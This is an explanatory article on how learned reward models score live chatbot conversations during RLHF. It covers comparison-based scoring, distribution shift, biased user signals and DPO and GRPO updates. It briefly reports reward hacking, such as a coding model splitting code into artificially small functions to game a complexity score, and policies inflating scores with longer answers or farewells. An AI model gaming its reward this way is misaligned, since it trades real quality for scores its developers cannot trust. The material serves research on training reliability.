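# Using a learned reward model to label live conversations: how its errors can compound in training, and how drift is caught

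## How a reward model comes to label live conversations

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers collect judgments of the system's answers and train it to produce more like the ones people approved. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the idea to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system toward a goal. By 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using RLHF on their chatbots (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

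The standard version uses two models. The *policy* is the language model being trained, which answers users. The *reward model* predicts how people would judge a response and outputs that prediction as a number, called the score. Casper and colleagues divide the process into three steps: collect people's feedback on the policy's responses, fit a reward model to that feedback, then adjust the policy so that its responses score highly. Developers usually repeat these steps.

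Before a product launches, annotators, who are paid to judge responses, can supply all the feedback. Once the product is running, the company also has its users' conversations. It can use the reward model to score responses to this week's user requests, train the policy on those scores, release the updated policy, and collect next week's conversations from it. One pass through this sequence is a *round*.

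### One exchange, followed through a round

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her bread came out flat and asks why. The chatbot answers that the yeast was probably dead. She reads this and closes the window. The company's logs contain her question and one answer, but nothing to show whether the answer helped.

To train the policy, the company feeds her message back to it, along with any earlier conversation, and the policy writes four new responses. One lists five possible causes, one asks how old the yeast was, one consoles her, and one repeats that the yeast was dead. The reward model gives them 2.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.4. No user or employee reads these responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training update then makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Here, the policy becomes more likely to list causes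 and less likely to just repeat that the yeast was dead. The update changes numerical settings that the policy uses for every answer, so it may now also list causes when someone asks about a stalled car.

The company then tests the new policy and deploys it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a cycle at Meta, for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. It ran a seven-day A/B test on each of those eight, giving randomly chosen users either the new version or the current one.

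The next person who asks about flat bread gets a list of causes from the policy. Whether he replies and what he says depend on that list. His conversation becomes raw material for the following round, so the reward model's scores have changed both the policy and the data the company will have next time.

### Why the scores come from a model

A *user signal* is something a user does that hints at satisfaction, such as giving a thumbs-up or a heart reaction, or continuing to chat. Training on these signals alone is hard because they are scarce. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that 1.25% of user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, expressed praise or satisfaction. Users correct more often than they praise, and about a quarter of the messages were second attempts that carried some feedback. But a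 correction only concerns the response the user saw.

The larger gap is in scoring responses that users never see. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta chatbot trained for roughly 10,000 steps, with 128 items per step and four candidate responses per prompt. If each item was one prompt, the run needed about five million scores within one or two days, which is faster than any team of annotators works.

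Before chatbots were common, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that training a policy directly from a person's feedback would require feedback on every interaction, and that reinforcement learning needs too many interactions to make this practical. With a reward model, people judge a sample of interactions and the model predicts their judgments on the rest. They also saw a diagnostic benefit, because when a system misbehaves, its developers can check whether the reward model scored the wrong thing highly or the policy failed to achieve a high score.

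The drawback is that every score is a prediction. When the reward model gave the response listing five causes a 2.0, it was generalizing from earlier judgments to a response that no person had judged. If the score was wrong, nothing in that training step would reveal the error.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert explains that this works because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. He also cautions that the chosen answer is only better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

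The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. If the reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

The list of five causes scores 2.0 and the question about the yeast's age scores 1.2. The formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69, so the reward model predicts that people would choose the list about seven times in ten. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. During training, each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's actual choice. The penalty here is 0.37 if the annotator picks the list and 1.17 if they pick the question. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty.

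Only differences between scores matter. The RLHF Book shows that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A score of 2.0 is neither good nor bad by itself, and an average score of 2.0 may not mean the same thing after a company retrains its reward model. Nie and colleagues instead report a *reward model win rate*, which is how often the reward model scores the new policy's response above the old policy's response to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change this rate, but the rate is still a prediction by the same model whose scores trained the policy.

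A company can also train a reward model on user signals. Han and colleagues trained one, P[Love], to output the probability that a user will put a heart on a response. Such a score predicts a user's action, which may have little to do with whether the response was right. P[Love] was poor at separating factual responses from false ones.

### Three set-ups that go by similar names

"Learning from user feedback" can mean any of three arrangements, and the differences decide where errors come from.

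Some systems train directly on user signals, without a reward model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe this for Tab, the feature of the Cursor code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and users accept or reject its suggestions, which provides plenty of feedback for training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar method for Cursor's coding agent, with new versions released as often as every five hours. Frequent releases keep the data *on-policy*, meaning that the model being trained is also the one that produced the responses. User signals can still mislead, but this method has no learned reward model that could become outdated.

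Training on a reward model's scores differs from training directly on user feedback. Han and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from user feedback, but they used users' heart reactions to train a reward model, P[Love], and then trained the policy on its scores. A reward model like this can score any response, including ones it has never seen. If nobody updates it, it stays the same while the policy changes.

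In the remaining arrangement, a company retrains the reward model between rounds. Nie and colleagues train reward models in each development cycle, after deploying a policy and gathering data from it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes periodically recalibrating a reward model against human preference labels. The data used for retraining matters more than the retraining itself. *Fresh labels* are people's new judgments of the current policy's responses. A company that retrains on the old reward model's own scores adds no human judgment, however many conversations it processes.

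| Set-up | What supplies the score | Which responses can get one | What goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training on user signals | A user's action | Those that a user saw | Data from earlier policies |
| Training on a fixed reward model | A prediction from past judgments | Any | The reward model |
| Retraining the reward model between rounds | A prediction from past and newer judgments | Any | The reward model, until the next retraining |

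### What a moving policy does to a fixed reward model

A reward model trained once on annotators' comparisons learns from a narrow set of data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes this data as a product of two distributions: the prompts chosen for labelling, and the responses that one policy, the *reference policy*, gave to them. Live use can change both. *Distribution shift* is the difference between the conversations the reward model learned from and those it now scores.

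Some of the shift comes from users. Jin and colleagues measured the variety of requests in several datasets by the average distance between requests in a numerical representation of meaning. WildChat scored 0.865, while HH-RLHF, an early annotated dataset, scored 0.751. The newer HelpSteer2 scored 0.848, so annotated data can come close to live traffic in variety, though the content may still differ.

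The rest of the error comes from training itself, and better annotation beforehand cannot remove it. Suppose annotators compared answers that gave one cause with answers that gave up to five, and mostly preferred more causes. The reward model then scores longer lists higher, the policy's lists grow, and soon the reward model is scoring lists of fifteen, which no annotator judged. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) measured this kind of decay outside chat, in a system where one model makes proposals and a learned reward model predicts how well each will turn out. The proposals were carried out and the predictions compared with the results. Early in training, a fixed reward model gave feedback about as reliable as one that was recalibrated along the way, but it became less reliable as the proposing model changed, so a check made only at the start would have missed the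 decline.

The score in all these cases is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the judgment that is wanted. *Overoptimisation* is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still means better responses. An answer that lists five causes may help the baker more than one that lists two. An answer that lists fifteen scores higher still, but she gives up reading it halfway through. Finding the point where responses stop improving requires a second measure of quality. In simulations, researchers use a larger model's score in place of human judgment and call it the *gold reward*. In a live product, the second measure has to come from people.

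*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a coding model that splits its code into artificially small functions because a complexity measure rewards them. Hacking and overoptimisation often occur together, but a policy can be overoptimised without using any identifiable trick if its answers have become slightly worse overall.

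*KL divergence* measures how far the trained policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. It is the sum, over all possible responses, of the new probability times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero if no probabilities have changed. If the reference policy answers the bread question with the list half the time and with the question about yeast the other half, and training changes those shares to 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

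Developers often subtract a multiple of this number from the reward, so that the policy benefits from moving away from the reference only if the reward rises by more than the penalty. In the example, the move raises the average score from 1.6 to 1.92, a gain of 0.32. With a multiplier of 1, the penalty is 0.37, which exceeds the gain; with a multiplier of 0.1, it is 0.037, well below the gain. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that such a penalty limits the damage a bad proxy can do but does not improve the proxy. Some recent training recipes omit the penalty, but the examples cited in that paper concern reasoning tasks, and at least one uses rewards that follow fixed rules, so they provide little evidence about omitting it when the reward is learned. The choice of reference also matters. Nie and colleagues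 measure distance from an average of earlier versions of the model, and because that average moves, a policy can stay close to it and still end up far from where it began.

### Correcting a mistake or building on it

The reward model that overrates long lists makes the policy's answers longer after one round of training. If the company then asks people to compare some of these answers with shorter ones, the people will pick the shorter ones, the retrained reward model will give lower scores for length, and the next round will undo the damage. Deployment helps in this case because it produces the responses that the reward model scores wrongly, and people who can recognize the error then review them.

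If the company keeps the old reward model, the model will repeat its mistake on the same conversations and the lists will keep growing. Short answers will become rare in the logs. A later retraining that uses only the answers users saw will then have few short answers to compare with the long ones, and so little evidence that length was a problem. Engineers call this kind of unintended change *drift*, whether in the policy's behaviour or in the reward model's accuracy. One way to measure it is with an *audit set*, a sample of live conversations that people judge and the company keeps out of all training.

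Sources disagree about how far users correct the reward model's mistakes. Jackson and colleagues argue that people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a simulated test, so each attempted hack amounts to a bug report, provided that the reward truly captures what users want. Casper and colleagues give a reason to doubt that condition, because people can be misled and a policy trained on their approval can be rewarded for misleading them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* is stricter, holding that only fresh labels on the trained policy's outputs can reliably show when its rewards and people's preferences have diverged. For any such loop, the question is whether each round adds evidence of the reward model's mistakes or only more of the behaviour they produced.

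## Training the reward model and turning its scores into training data

Much of what a reward model gets wrong depends on the labels it was trained on. A company can pay annotators to compare responses, or derive labels from its own users' behavior.

### Choosing what to predict

Comparisons let the company pick the conversations, write the instructions and throw out bad examples. Nie and colleagues dropped pairs whose two responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, because a model trained on such pairs could learn to score responses by those features. The remaining comparisons supplied the main reward for Meta's characters. User signals played a smaller part because they stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

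Disagreement among annotators matters more when testing a reward model than when training it. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair in a sample of user traffic. Training barely changed accuracy on test pairs labeled by one person (59.0% before, 60.2% in the best case). On pairs where all three people agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%, whether the training labels came from one person or from unanimous agreement. A team that can collect only some repeat judgments should start with the test set. These annotators were choosing the more engaging response, which is a matter of taste. Nie and colleagues warn that factual work may need stricter agreement in training too.

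User signals come from the person who asked the question, and no one has to be paid to provide them. Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow written guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users. They require a signal to occur often enough to supply data, correlate with long-term satisfaction, and have a clear meaning.

To apply the satisfaction test, they checked whether new users who left reactions were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, adjusting for how much each person used the product that day. Heart reactions had the strongest positive association with staying, followed by thumbs-up, while thumbs-down had a negative one. Someone who already likes the product may both leave hearts and come back, and first-day use is only a rough measure of liking, so these results don't show that earning more hearts makes people stay.

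The tests don't show which signal is best for every product. Nie and colleagues tried five signals on Meta's characters: continuing the chat within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept only continuing the chat and the thumbs-up. Han and colleagues chose the heart for Meta's general assistant.

Users' follow-up messages carry more information than button presses. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on follow-up messages from WildChat. In a sample of 10,000, a language model classified 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. They then sorted the full collection into explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They discarded most of the neutral messages and kept about 186,000 examples, labelled 1 to 4.

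These labels have an order but no fixed spacing, so the reward model learns three probabilities: that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is 1 plus their sum. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the response scores 2.6. On a benchmark built to detect models that score style above substance, the larger version picked the better response 69.7% of the time, against 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0%, lower than most of the conventional models. Peng and colleagues also found that, with training sets of equal size, drawing the examples from ten times as many people produced a better reward model.

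A company might instead ask a strong language model, rather than its users, to judge the responses. But in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found that such a judge can miss corrections prompted by user feedback. They planted errors in good answers, then had a model revise each answer with and without a user's comment. When only the revision with the comment fixed the error, a strong model judge preferred it 54.6% of the time if a large model had written the revisions and 80.9% if a small one had. In real conversations the rates were 34% and 54%, but those figures are less reliable because the automatic check for a successful fix agreed only weakly with human annotators.

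User feedback needs sorting before it can train a general reward model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide whether each piece of criticism would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% would. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then object that it isn't vegan. Her complaint reflects her own diet, and a reward model trained on it would give a good recipe a lower score for everyone else.

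### Reading the score of a rare event

Users of Meta's assistant put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. A model that always predicted "no heart" would be right about 99.9% of the time but useless. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of a million examples, 10% of which had received a heart. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request, the response and a yes-or-no label.

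This *upsampling* gives the model more hearts to learn from, but it also inflates the output. To recover a real probability, first turn the output into odds, the chance of a heart divided by the chance of no heart. Then multiply by the ratio of the real base odds to the base odds in the training set:

real odds = raw odds × (0.001/0.999) / (0.1/0.9) ≈ raw odds × 0.0090.

A raw output of 0.50 means odds of 1. Multiplying those odds by the correction factor gives 0.0090, which converts back to a probability of 0.0090/1.0090, or about a 0.9% chance of a heart. A raw output of 0.10 becomes 0.1%, the average rate, and 0.90 becomes 7.5%. The correction assumes that the team sampled at random both from the messages with hearts and from those without.

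The correction never changes which of two responses scores higher, so a team that only ranks responses can ignore it. It matters when a team sets a cut-off, adds the score to another reward or uses it as a forecast. Han and colleagues' baseline policy had an average score of 0.022 on a fixed set of prompts, about 22 times the rate at which users left hearts.

On held-out conversations, their reward model scored a response with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. Its scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10). But the 85% comes from comparing responses across different conversations, so a model can do well on this test by recognizing the kinds of conversation that attract hearts. Policy training requires the model to pick the best of several responses in the same conversation, which is harder.

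Han and colleagues tested whether yes-or-no labels could teach that skill. They took a public set of annotators' comparisons, randomly kept one response from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 otherwise. A reward model trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. The experiment did not test how much distortion the hearts themselves introduce, because its labels came from annotators who had been asked to judge the response.

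### How reactions mislead

Most satisfied users don't react to a response. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reaction, such as copying a response, as happening only when the user both liked the response and was inclined to act. A missing reaction can therefore mean that the user didn't like the response or that she wasn't inclined to act.

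Suppose users like 80% of responses in both factual questions and casual chat. If half of users would copy a factual answer they like, 40% of factual answers get copied. Users like two-thirds of the remaining 60% (0.8 × 0.5 / 0.6). In casual chat, where perhaps 2% of users would copy anything, users like about 80% of the uncopied responses. A reward model that treats "not copied" as "bad" is therefore wrong about most uncopied responses in both settings, and it learns to score casual replies lower than factual ones because they are copied less often.

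Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate how likely a user is to like a response, and another to estimate how likely a user who likes it is to act, for example by copying it. They use both to estimate how likely each unmarked response is to be good, and show that this removes the bias if the two models' estimates are correct. Live logs aren't enough to check those estimates. A 1% copy rate could mean that users like 80% of responses and copy 1.25% of those, or that they like 2% and copy 50% of those. The researchers tested the method by simulating users' reactions on datasets with known ratings, so they had the true answers, which would not be available in a product.

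Nie and colleagues found four more specific biases in their user-signal models:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question. They wait for the concrete answer that follows. The model learns to prefer long answers over questions, so in the bread example it would underrate the response that asks how old the yeast is.
- **Ending bias.** Users tend to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model comes to score pleasantries highly. Han and colleagues saw the same pattern with hearts: messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.
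- **Unequal positive rates.** The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict reactions fairly well by identifying the activity, without assessing the response.
- **Confounding context.** A user who was already pleased two turns ago is more likely to react well now. The model gives too much weight to that earlier mood and too little to the latest response.

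These biases do different amounts of harm. If a reward model adds half a point to every response in a romantic role-play, the order of the four candidates for one prompt stays the same. A bias toward long answers or farewells does change the order, and the policy can raise its scores by writing longer answers or more farewells. The bias toward romantic role-play becomes harmful in the same way when a response can change the activity, for instance by turning an ordinary chat romantic.

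People rarely reward a chatbot for declining a request, even when it should decline. P[Love], the heart model, sometimes penalized proper refusals. Han and colleagues tried filtering the training data with a simple safety classifier, but this barely reduced the problem. They left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward during policy training.

Peng and colleagues had far more success with a small correction. A language model checked the negative reactions and found about 572 in which the user had complained about a justified refusal. With those labels corrected, the reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5%. On harmless requests, however, it preferred a helpful answer to a refusal in only 72.0% of cases, down from 97.0%, a decline their discussion does not address. Correcting fewer than 600 of 186,000 labels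 had greatly changed the model's preferences on both kinds of request. One likely reason for the different outcomes is that Peng and colleagues could find and fix explicit complaints, whereas in the heart data a good refusal and a dull answer both simply lacked a heart.

Politeness causes the opposite mistake. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) built small agents and used a separate model to judge from simulated users' reactions which attempts had succeeded. The agents trained on those attempts every night. An early version of the judge classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with more than 90% confidence. In a customer-service test, a later version interpreted the reactions correctly but still accepted failed attempts as successes. The customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they didn't know when the agent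 had failed to complete a task and thanked it anyway. Interpreting their words more accurately would not have helped. Failures of this kind made up 80% of what the agent then trained on.

Some users also vote to steer or damage the system, which is easier when the signal is rare. Suppose a group sends one message in 10,000 and adds a heart to every response it gets, while everyone else adds one to 0.1% of responses. The group then supplies about one in eleven hearts, and upsampling carries that share into the training set. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial, but they kept those examples to avoid introducing new biases through filtering. Limiting how many reactions count per person would reduce a small group's influence, but it would also discard some data from enthusiastic users.

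### Selecting and scoring live conversations

A large product generates more conversations than can be used for training. At Meta, Nie and colleagues first removed conversations that failed privacy or safety checks. They then converted each prompt into a numerical representation of its meaning and discarded prompts whose representations were close together, so that common messages such as "good morning" wouldn't dominate the sample. Finally, they balanced the sample by language, region, and the purpose and length of the conversation. They also required at least 10% of samples to be the opening turn of a conversation and limited each character to 3%.

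Prompts from recent conversations make better training data than prompts from older ones. In a live comparison, a policy trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations beat one trained on prompts from earlier versions by 10.6% on Meta's measure of how much active users engaged.

To score a response, Nie and colleagues give the reward model the system's instructions, the character's description, the conversation so far and the response. The model gets no information about what happens afterwards, so in the bread example it can assess whether a list of causes looks helpful but not whether the next loaf rises.

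Earlier turns in a conversation also affect the policy directly, and changing the reward model won't fix this. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could no longer raise the score. The policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy imitating the style of earlier turns, and they now clean the prompts as well.

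Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. A reward model could add 5 to the scores of all responses to prompts about bread, and nothing to those about cars, without changing its predictions. Each prompt therefore has its own baseline score, which reflects irrelevant features. Nie and colleagues found that longer conversations received systematically lower scores. When they selected "difficult" prompts by low average score, role-play and romantic conversations made up four times their proper share of the selection.

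They now choose prompts whose responses vary widely in score. The four bread responses, at 2.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.4, average 1.15 and have a variance of 0.33. If four responses about a stalled car scored −2.9, −3.0, −3.0 and −3.1, their average would be far lower, but their variance would be only 0.005, so the policy would learn very little from them about what to prefer. Variance is useful because a prompt's baseline does not affect it. But high variance can come from erratic scoring as well as from real differences in quality, so this method may also favour prompts on which the reward model is unreliable.

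Reward models trained on absolute labels are less prone to the baseline problem. On 948 held-out WildChat responses, Peng and colleagues found that their model separated well-received responses from badly received ones across different prompts much better than conventional reward models did. Their model had an advantage, because the same procedure produced its training labels and the test labels. Absolute labels also bring back the unequal positive rates, because a score that is comparable across activities will reflect how freely people give praise in each one.

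### Three ways to turn scores into an update

The simplest method is *rejection sampling*. The team keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt only if it clears a threshold, then trains the policy on the kept responses as if they were ideal answers. With a threshold of 1.5, the team keeps the list of five causes (2.0) as a training example and discards the other three bread responses and all four responses about the car.

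Because prompts have different baseline scores, a fixed threshold also affects which topics enter the training set. The company also has to reset the threshold whenever it retrains the reward model. Nie and colleagues rebuild this dataset from recent traffic for every new version, with some candidates written by larger models that Meta doesn't deploy. They use predictions of whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only as extra scores for ranking these candidates, because they judged those predictions too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning.

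A second method uses *preference pairs*. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair, and the policy learns to favour one over the other. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), the penalty for a preferred response A and a rejected response B is

−ln σ(β × [ln(p_new(A)/p_ref(A)) − ln(p_new(B)/p_ref(B))]),

where p_new and p_ref are the probabilities that the current and reference policies give to a response, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and β sets how strongly the formula counts movement away from the reference. For the bread prompt, A is the list and B is the response that repeats that the yeast was dead. Before training, the two policies are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the penalty is 0.69. If training makes A 1.5 times as likely and B half as likely, then with β at 0.1 the penalty falls to 0.64.

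The formula doesn't use the scores themselves, so a gap of 1.6 between A and B has the same effect as a gap of 0.1. The two middle responses have no effect.

The results also depend on which policy wrote the responses. Peng and colleagues used their reward model to choose response pairs for training an 8-billion-parameter model. When the original model wrote all the responses in advance, the trained model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 58.6. When the current policy wrote eight new responses per prompt during training, the average reached 62.6. They suggest that as the policy changes, responses written in advance no longer match what it produces.

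A third method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), uses every response. It subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

The bread scores average 1.15, with a standard deviation of 0.57, so the list's advantage is (2.0 − 1.15)/0.57, or about +1.49. Training then raises or lowers each response's probability in proportion to its advantage.

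| Response to the bread question | Score | Rejection sampling, threshold 1.5 | Preference pair | Group-relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists five causes | 2.0 | Kept | Preferred | +1.49 |
| Asks how old the yeast is | 1.2 | Dropped | Unused | +0.09 |
| Consoles her | 1.0 | Dropped | Unused | −0.26 |
| Repeats that the yeast was dead | 0.4 | Dropped | Rejected | −1.31 |

Suppose the question about the yeast should have scored 2.1, but the bias against clarifying questions lowered its score by 0.9. Rejection sampling then trains the policy to write the list and teaches it nothing about the question. The preference pair omits the best response. GRPO gives the question an advantage of +0.09 instead of the +1.02 it would have received with correct scores, so the policy still learns to ask, but much more weakly.

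GRPO can make as large an update from four nearly equal responses as from four very different ones, even when the differences are only noise in the reward model. If all the gaps between the scores shrank to a tenth of their size, the standard deviation would shrink too and the advantages would stay the same. In Meta's live test of the two reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO still beat DPO with fresh pairs by 1.52% on the measure of how many users engaged. Nie and colleagues think GRPO did better because of the extra information in the full set of scores.

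### Combining several rewards

Most companies train on more than one reward. Han and colleagues combined P[Love] with scores from helpfulness and safety models trained on annotators' comparisons. They fixed the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and tried 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for P[Love]. Each reward had its own set of prompts, chosen to resemble that reward model's training data. A response to a P[Love] prompt therefore gets no helpfulness score, so only the other training tasks and the KL penalty limit what the model does to raise P[Love]. They suggest that a future version could count P[Love] only when the helpfulness score is also high.

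The alternative is to add several scores for the same response, and then the units matter as much as the weights. Suppose the list of causes has a helpfulness score of 2.0 and a raw heart probability of 0.02, while the consoling response has 1.0 and 0.30. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the list wins by 1.41 to 0.79. If an engineer first converts the heart probabilities to log-odds, as is common, they become −3.89 and −0.85, and the consoling response wins by 0.45 to 0.23. Correcting the raw probabilities for upsampling would instead favor the list, because it would shrink the heart reward almost to nothing. The weights and judgments are the same in every version, so a team that adds rewards has to check how much each one varies among responses to the same prompt.

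### When a reward model is worth having

Using a reward model takes extra computing and introduces new errors. A company with plentiful user signals can train on them directly, as Cursor does, and a chatbot company can do the same with users' follow-up messages. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares the probability the policy gives each word of a response with and without the user's next message in its context. For example, if a user asks for only yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the policy gives the extra words a lower probability when the complaint is in its context, and training makes those words less likely. Like Cursor's method, this one learns only from responses that users saw.

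The video company Kuaishou compared the two approaches on live traffic in its system for generating short-video recommendations, described in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). In the reward-model version, the policy produced new recommendations for the reward model to score, which took so much computing that Kuaishou could do it for only 1% of users. The direct version used how long people had watched each video, compared with their own history for videos of similar length to avoid favouring long ones. Videos in the top quarter of a training batch by this measure got an advantage of +1, those a user marked as disliked got −1, and the rest got 0.

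| Change from the previous system, main app | Reward model | Direct user signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

Direct signals did slightly better on time in the app, the company's main measure, and the reward model did much better on likes, comments and forwards. The results differed because the reward model combined several goals, while the direct reward came mostly from viewing time. The test is therefore better evidence about which target to choose than about whether to use a learned model. The setting also suited direct signals especially well, since everyone who sees a video produces a viewing time. A chatbot that receives a heart on one message in a thousand gets much less direct feedback.

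The argument for a learned scorer is strongest when a user will judge only one attempt and better attempts are possible. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with AI agents doing office and research tasks for simulated users. The agent completed each task once and received one score and one comment. The system then restored a saved copy of the files and had the agent try seven more times, without showing these attempts to the user. A frozen copy of the original model used the first attempt and the user's feedback to write a list of criteria, then scored the seven attempts against it. The policy was trained on those scores with group-relative advantages.

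More attempts raise the quality of the best one available, but scoring errors may lead the system to pick a different one. Suppose each score is off by at most ε, apart from any offset that all the attempts share. The chosen attempt may be overrated by ε and the best one underrated by ε, so the chosen attempt is at most 2ε worse than the best. Extra attempts are sure to help when they raise the expected best result by more than 2ε.

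Tan and colleagues measured both quantities on 100 research tasks, with quality on a scale from 0 to 100. A typical attempt scored 29.9, and the best of seven averaged 60.1. The attempt that the scorer ranked highest averaged 50.2, so scoring errors lost about a third of the possible gain. When the scorer wrote its criteria without the user's feedback, its top-ranked attempt averaged only 44.1.

Gains from training were smaller. On new research tasks, the untrained agent scored 21.3. Training directly on the users' scores, with one attempt per task, raised this to 37.0, or 38.4 with twice as many updates. Adding seven attempts per task, rated by the learned scorer, raised it to 41.2, and a second run reached 40.7. With only three or five extra attempts, the agent reached 33.9 and 36.5, no better than direct training. Seven attempts scored without user feedback gave 37.4. In this setting,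 the learned scorer improved on direct training only when there were enough extra attempts and its criteria were based on a real user's judgment.

Mixing human and model scores can also make training penalize good responses, because the scorer in this study tended to be more generous than the users. Suppose a user gives the live attempt 0.6, and the scorer gives seven attempts that deserve 0.5 an average of 0.75. If all eight are in one group, the live attempt falls below the average, so training makes the best response less likely. When Tan and colleagues tried such mixing, this happened in 29 of the 54 groups where the live attempt clearly deserved a positive advantage. Their method therefore keeps the user's score out of the group and uses it only to write the criteria.

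They also tested an agent trained on feedback in which 80% of the comments were deliberately misleading. After a short run, it still scored slightly higher than one trained without user feedback (29.0 against 28.2). The numerical scores in that test remained accurate, so it doesn't cover a user who lies about the result. The simulated users also had a detailed list of requirements to grade against. Kongsilp's customers, who thanked the agent for work it hadn't done, would have given the scorer much worse feedback to start from.

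## Why the reward model misjudges new conversations

Each comparison in a reward model's training data consists of a prompt, two responses from a policy, and a person's choice between them. All of these can change after a company collects its labels. Users bring new requests, the policy starts writing responses unlike the labelled ones, and people's preferences may change. New prompts and responses require more labels, but changed preferences also make some of the old labels wrong, so the company has to replace them.

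Any resulting error matters more than its average size suggests, because training raises the probability of responses the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates.

### New kinds of response

The reward model that learned from lists of one to five causes came to score longer lists higher. Suppose people like six causes best, but this model can only add the same fixed amount to the score for each extra cause. On lists of one to five, its scores predict the annotators' choices well. Ten times as many of these comparisons would make the estimate of that fixed amount more precise, but a list of fifteen would still score higher than a list of six.

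Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show why more data of the same kind doesn't fix the reward model's errors on new conversations. Training finds the reward model that best fits people's judgments of the starting policy's responses. Once the policy has changed, the company needs the one that best fits judgments of the new responses, which is generally a different model unless the reward model can reproduce human judgment exactly. In a toy task, they trained a very small reward model on an initial policy's actions and then trained the policy against it. As the policy changed, the reward model became less accurate, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. They propose reweighting the old labels to correct for the change in policy.

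Production reward models have billions of parameters and can represent curves as well as lines, so the toy task exaggerates this limit. But even a large model needs examples to learn where a curve bends, and the starting policy rarely wrote lists of fifteen items.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* reaches a similar conclusion by splitting the reward model's error into separate terms. Adding more labels like the existing ones improves the fit to the old data, while labelling responses closer to those of the current policy reduces the mismatch between old and new data. The analysis gives no formula for dividing a labelling budget between the two.

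### New kinds of prompt

A chatbot's prompt includes the whole conversation so far, so it changes when either the users' messages or the policy's replies change. Users start asking for new things, as they did when Meta's characters gained the ability to make images. Once the policy has learned to answer questions with lists, many conversations contain a list by the third turn, and a reward model trained earlier has rarely scored a reply that follows one.

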